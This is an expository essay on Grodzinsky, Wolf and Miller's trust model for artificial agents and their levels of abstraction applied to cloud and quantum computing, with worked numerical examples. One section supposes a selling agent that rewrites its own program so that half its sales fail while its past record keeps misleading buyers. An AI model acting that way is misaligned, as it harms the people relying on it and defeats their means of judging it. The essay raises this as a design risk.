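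The model uses the class structure of object-oriented programming, in which a programmer defines a general class and then subclasses that inherit its features and add their own. The general class is "TRUST", written in capitals to distinguish it from the ordinary word. Social norms and references from other people belong to the general class because they matter both in person and online, while physical closeness belongs only to face-to-face trust. The trustor and trustee may each be human or artificial, and their contact may be physical or electronic, which gives eight subclasses.

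| Trustor → trustee | Physical contact | Electronic contact |
|---|---|---|
| Human → human | A child trusts her mother to feed her | Two colleagues know each other only by email |
| Human → artificial | A patient lets a robot lift him | A reader relies on a web bot |
| Artificial → human | A robot hands a tool to the person beside it | A shopping agent pays a seller online |
| Artificial → artificial | Two robots coordinate by hand signals | Two web bots exchange data |

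A robot that talks to someone in the same room counts as physically present, even if it has no face, but if they talk by telephone, the interaction counts as electronic.

The eight subclasses are only a first sorting. A three-year-old who trusts her mother to feed her and a forty-year-old who trusts her employer to pay her belong to the same subclass, though they have little else in common. Developers therefore also have to describe the social and technical setting of the two parties and their communication. The model helps developers ask the right questions, but it doesn't determine how much trust a particular agent deserves.

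Grodzinsky and colleagues point to robots.txt, a text file, as evidence that people already trust artificial agents. Since the early days of the web, site owners have used it to ask web-crawling programs to stay out of parts of a site. Compliance is voluntary, yet Sun and colleagues, whom the paper cites, found the file on more than 38% of the websites they examined in 2007, and a year later they reported 2.2 million such files.

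These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Adding the file takes a minute, and an owner with something secret would use a password. If trust means taking a risk with something that matters, many of these owners may have trusted the crawlers very little.

### An agent that seems to trust

The 2011 paper first uses levels of abstraction to describe a web search. At one level, the user and Google share the goal of exchanging information about relevant sites. At another, Google has no information about what the user ultimately wants to achieve. The paper explicitly appeals to Floridi and Sanders later, where the artificial agent is the trustor. There, Grodzinsky and colleagues consider behavior that an outside observer would take to be based on trust, such as a shopping agent checking a seller's reliability as well as the price. They don't claim that a program experiences trust as a person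 does.

Taddeo's work suggests one way to program such an agent. The agent divides the number of a seller's successful actions by the seller's total number of actions and buys only if the result reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.95. One seller has delivered 97 of 100 orders and charges $50, while another has delivered 80 of 100 and charges $40. The agent buys from the first seller, despite the higher price. To the user, at LoA1, the agent seems to trust the first seller and distrust the second, while the designer, at LoA2, sees it perform a division and a comparison.

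Grodzinsky and colleagues say that they use levels as Floridi and Sanders do, but "without conceding that an AA [artificial agent] should be declared a moral agent". Why should outward behavior be enough for trust but not for moral agency? One answer is that their definition of trust is deliberately thin, and the capital letters in "TRUST" signal this, much as the asterisk in learning\* does. Nobody is likely to blame a shopping agent because it "TRUSTs" a seller. But Floridi could say that his definition of a moral agent is thin too, so the disagreement is partly about which words will mislead people.

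Developers have to specify what people usually leave vague when they trust each other. An honest newcomer who has delivered 9 of 10 orders scores 0.90, so the shopping agent rejects her. A seller with no orders has no score at all. The developer must decide how to treat both, and the buyer and seller might never learn of the decision. Grodzinsky and colleagues imagine someone who can't get a loan because an agent relied on data from a deep recession, and who can't find out why. They want people to be able to inspect an agent's criteria, or at least to trace individual decisions afterwards. If the criteria are a trade secret, a regulator or consultant could inspect them in confidence.

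### The advice against agents that modify themselves

A good record is useful evidence only if the agent stays much the same. Suppose a selling agent has handled 970 of 1,000 sales properly and then rewrites its program in a way that spoils every second sale. After k more sales its success ratio is

(970 + 0.5k) / (1,000 + k),

which first falls below 0.95 when k reaches 45. A buyer with that threshold would make about 45 more purchases, and some 22 of them would go wrong. If the seller had started with 990 successes, the buyer would have taken about 89 purchases to notice. The better the agent's reputation, the longer it misleads.

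Grodzinsky and colleagues think that software is especially prone to such breaks. People usually change gradually, but a software agent can change abruptly, even several times during one conversation with a human. A developer could program it to change slowly, but a software fault or an unexpected situation might still cause an abrupt change.

Trust built over time also depends on knowing who the other party is. Two customers who used an agent two years apart may have dealt with very different programs under the same name. Grodzinsky and colleagues ask when an agent has changed so much that a reasonable person should stop relying on its history. They don't give a cutoff but recommend that developers be open about an agent's identity and versions.

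A designer can set the parameters of an unmodifiable agent and test them before release. If an agent will modify itself in circumstances nobody can foresee, pre-release tests cover only its first version. Safeguards might limit later changes, provided the agent can't eventually change the safeguards too.

The paper concludes that developers should severely limit agents' self-modification after release and perhaps avoid it altogether. It also recommends limits on neural nets, which learn from examples and make decisions that are hard to explain. It favors agents that are "boringly predictable" over agents that adapt as humans do.

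Developers have largely ignored the paper's advice about neural nets, which today's language-model agents run on. Users of these agents still get some of the assurance that the advice was meant to provide if the developer keeps the weights fixed between releases and gives each version its own name. An agent that saves notes to memory weakens this assurance, because its behavior can change while its version name stays the same.

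A more basic difficulty is that an agent can be predictable at one level and unpredictable at another. A mail filter with fixed rules is predictable at LoA2, but at LoA1 it may get worse every month as senders of junk mail learn to get around the rules. A filter that keeps learning is harder to predict at LoA2, yet its user may find it steadier. As a reasonable compromise, the developer could retrain the filter on recent mail, test it and release it as a new version. Users then have to wait for improvements, but they don't have to rely on an untested program.

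### Cloud computing and the view of society

LoA1 covers a system's users and LoA2 covers the people who build it, but a system also affects other people. Grodzinsky and colleagues, in their paper on The Rules, use the term "penumbra" for the people whom someone's use of a computing artifact may affect. Wolf, Grodzinsky and Miller introduced a third level, LoAS, in a chapter for the 2012 volume on Floridi that Demir edited. Demir's preface explains that they needed it because new artificial agents affect the whole society as well as individuals.

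The chapter applies the three levels to cloud computing and quantum computing. It focuses on whether the professionals at LoA2 deserve the trust of the users at LoA1. The observables below are examples of what each level might include.

| Level | Cloud computing | Quantum computing |
|---|---|---|
| LoA1 | Whether files open, response time, price | The answer, waiting time, price |
| LoA2 | Location of copies, failed backups, who holds the keys | The program, error rates, number of runs |
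| LoAS | Dependence on one provider, simultaneous outages | Whose encrypted messages others can read |

Cloud computing means using hardware and software that someone else runs, over the internet. The provider can see that a customer's files opened this morning and that last night's backup failed, but the customer can see only that the files opened. Grodzinsky and colleagues therefore treat care of the customer's data and software as part of an implicit social contract. Customers have obligations too, such as not using their accounts to steal other customers' data. A company that distrusts the cloud and stays away for fear of a breach loses any competitive advantage the cloud would have given it.

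Some risks are hard for any one customer to see. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Prominent Concerns Accompanying Cloud Deployment*, governments, customers and civil society worry about dependence on a few very large providers that can fail in some of the same ways. They also worry about reliance on foreign providers and the effects on the environment.

Shared failures need a level of their own, as a simple example shows. Suppose each of ten hospitals runs its own server, which is down one day in a hundred, independently of the others. All ten then move to a cloud provider that is down one day in a thousand. Each hospital now has a tenth as many days of downtime, but the probability that all ten are down on the same day rises from 0.01¹⁰, practically zero, to 0.001, or about once every three years. If ambulances normally divert patients to another hospital when one is down, a day when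 all ten are down could do more harm than all the scattered failures it replaced.

No hospital could discover this from its own records. The provider might know that ten hospitals are its customers, but its systems wouldn't show that they rely on each other in emergencies. An observer has to combine the dates of the outages with information about where patients can go. LoAS therefore adds observables that the other two levels lack, which makes it more than a reminder to think about society.

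### Quantum computing: wrong answers and broken encryption

Floridi and Sanders had already applied the method to quantum observation, a problem in physics. Miller and his co-authors are interested in the people who will have to rely on quantum computers or live with their effects.

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of both values. Measuring a qubit yields one of the two values with a certain probability. A good quantum program makes the right answer likely, but a user may still get a wrong one. Grodzinsky and colleagues add that a quantum computer will be significantly more powerful than a digital computer of the same size. This claim is too general, since the known advantages are for particular problems, such as factoring very large numbers.

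Wrong answers matter less to a user who can check them. Anyone can confirm that 53 and 61 are factors of 3,233 by multiplying them. If a program finds the factors in half of its runs, the chance that ten independent runs all fail is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, and the user can recognize a right answer when she gets one.

Other answers are harder to check. Physics World's *Quantum computing in the cloud* describes how researchers used IBM's and Rigetti's quantum computers to calculate the binding energy of the deuteron, a proton and a neutron bound together. Operations on two qubits had a fidelity of about 95%. If that is treated roughly as a 95% chance of success, ten such operations in a row all succeed with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Physicists can check the result against the binding energy already known from experiments, but someone with a new problem may have no such check.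 At LoA1 she can't tell whether a strange result comes from faulty hardware or from the program's probabilistic nature. A developer at LoA2 who knows the error rates can at least estimate how much the hardware contributes.

An error that is rare for each user can also be serious at LoAS, because with millions of users even a very improbable error will probably reach somebody. Grodzinsky and colleagues recall that when an Intel processor made mistakes in certain divisions, the company at first said the error was extremely improbable and expensive to fix. Engineers worried about what would happen if such a chip were in an aircraft. Intel eventually replaced users' chips for free, which restored trust in the company.

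The researchers who studied the deuteron used both machines over the cloud, so the chapter's two cases now overlap. IBM launched its quantum cloud service in May 2016, and eWeek's *IBM Opens Up Quantum Computing to the Cloud* reports that about 40,000 users had run more than 275,000 experiments on a five-qubit machine. These users depend on a distant provider to look after their work and to report the machine's error rate honestly.

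The main social concern is encryption. Grodzinsky and colleagues warn that people with quantum computers will be able to decode "any encrypted message they capture," and they hold quantum developers morally responsible for the consequences. The warning is too broad. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on large numbers being hard to factor, and a large enough quantum computer could factor them with an algorithm Peter Shor published in 1994. But methods in which both parties already share a secret key are much less vulnerable, and in August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first standards for encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

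The narrower threat is still a good reason to use LoAS. Suppose someone copies a patient's encrypted medical records today and keeps them until a quantum computer can break the encryption. At LoA1 the thief sees a program that works, and at LoA2 the developer sees a correctly factored number. The harm appears only in a description that includes the patient, who has never used or built a quantum computer.

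A hospital that keeps using vulnerable encryption after a safer method becomes available shares responsibility for the theft. Under the second of The Rules, this doesn't reduce the developers' responsibility for effects they could foresee.

According to Demir, the chapter concludes that cloud and quantum computing raise new challenges for Information Ethics, Floridi's general moral theory, but that the theory could meet them. The examples support a more modest conclusion, that levels of abstraction help an observer find people whom a technology might harm but don't determine how much risk those people should have to accept.

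### Combining trust with levels

Grodzinsky, Wolf and Miller (2011), in *Quantum Computing and Cloud Computing*, use the levels and the trust model together and argue that both technologies could deeply affect society's trust in computing. Their subtitle, "Humans Trusting Humans via Machines," indicates how they see the relationship. In their paper on The Rules, Grodzinsky and colleagues classify users and cloud providers as humans who trust humans electronically, although a customer who stores her photographs in the cloud may think she is trusting a machine. They expect something similar in quantum computing, where developers will probably never meet most of their users and the algorithm is the medium of trust between them.

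This classification affects what a customer asks if her photographs disappear. If she thought she was trusting people, she will ask what the provider's staff did and who decided how often to make backups. But the human-to-machine category is still needed, because even a conscientious provider can run unreliable hardware, and she may also need to know how reliable the machine is.

The trust model identifies who relies on whom, and a level specifies what the trustor can observe. They connect through the principle that trust is riskier when the trustor knows less about the trustee. A customer who can't see failed backups takes a risk she can't estimate. If the provider publishes its backup results, it adds an observable to her level, and she needs less trust. The same reasoning supports the advice to developers about versions, since a version number lets users know when an old record may no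 longer apply.

### Naming levels after people

Floridi defines a level by its observables, while Miller and his co-authors name theirs after groups of people. These names help keep people in the description, which was Johnson and Miller's main concern. But members of the same group may observe different things. A company that sells photo storage may rent its disks from a larger provider, so it is a designer to its customers and a user to the provider. Society is even harder to treat as a single observer, because a regulator who can inspect a data center sees far more than someone who reads about an outage in the newspaper.

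The labels aren't standard either. In *Levels of abstraction and morality*, from the same 2012 volume, LoA₂ is the level at which Floridi and Sanders view systems as moral agents, and has nothing to do with designers. Two readers could agree that a claim holds "at LoA₂" but have different observables in mind, which is the kind of confusion Floridi wanted people to avoid by stating their level.

A later proposal from computer science would keep a level's observables and add a point of view, stated in an annotation outside the formal definition. For example, a level for cloud computing might contain response time, price and dates of outages, with the annotation "as one customer experiences them." A regulator could use the same observables with the annotation "across all customers" and look for outages that coincide.

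This seems the best way to understand LoA1, LoA2 and LoAS, as long as the note doesn't replace the list. "As society sees it" doesn't specify what to record. In the hospital example, an observer who considered all of society but recorded only each hospital's number of bad days would miss the danger, because without the dates they couldn't see that the failures coincide.

The group's later work is still about trust but gives levels of abstraction less prominence. In *Developing Automated Deceptions and the Impact on Trust*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2015) ask what deception is and when a developer may build it into a computing artifact. They also ask whether people should trust a technology because it enchants them. The abstract approaches these questions from the developer's perspective, as the earlier papers do at LoA2, but doesn't mention levels of abstraction.
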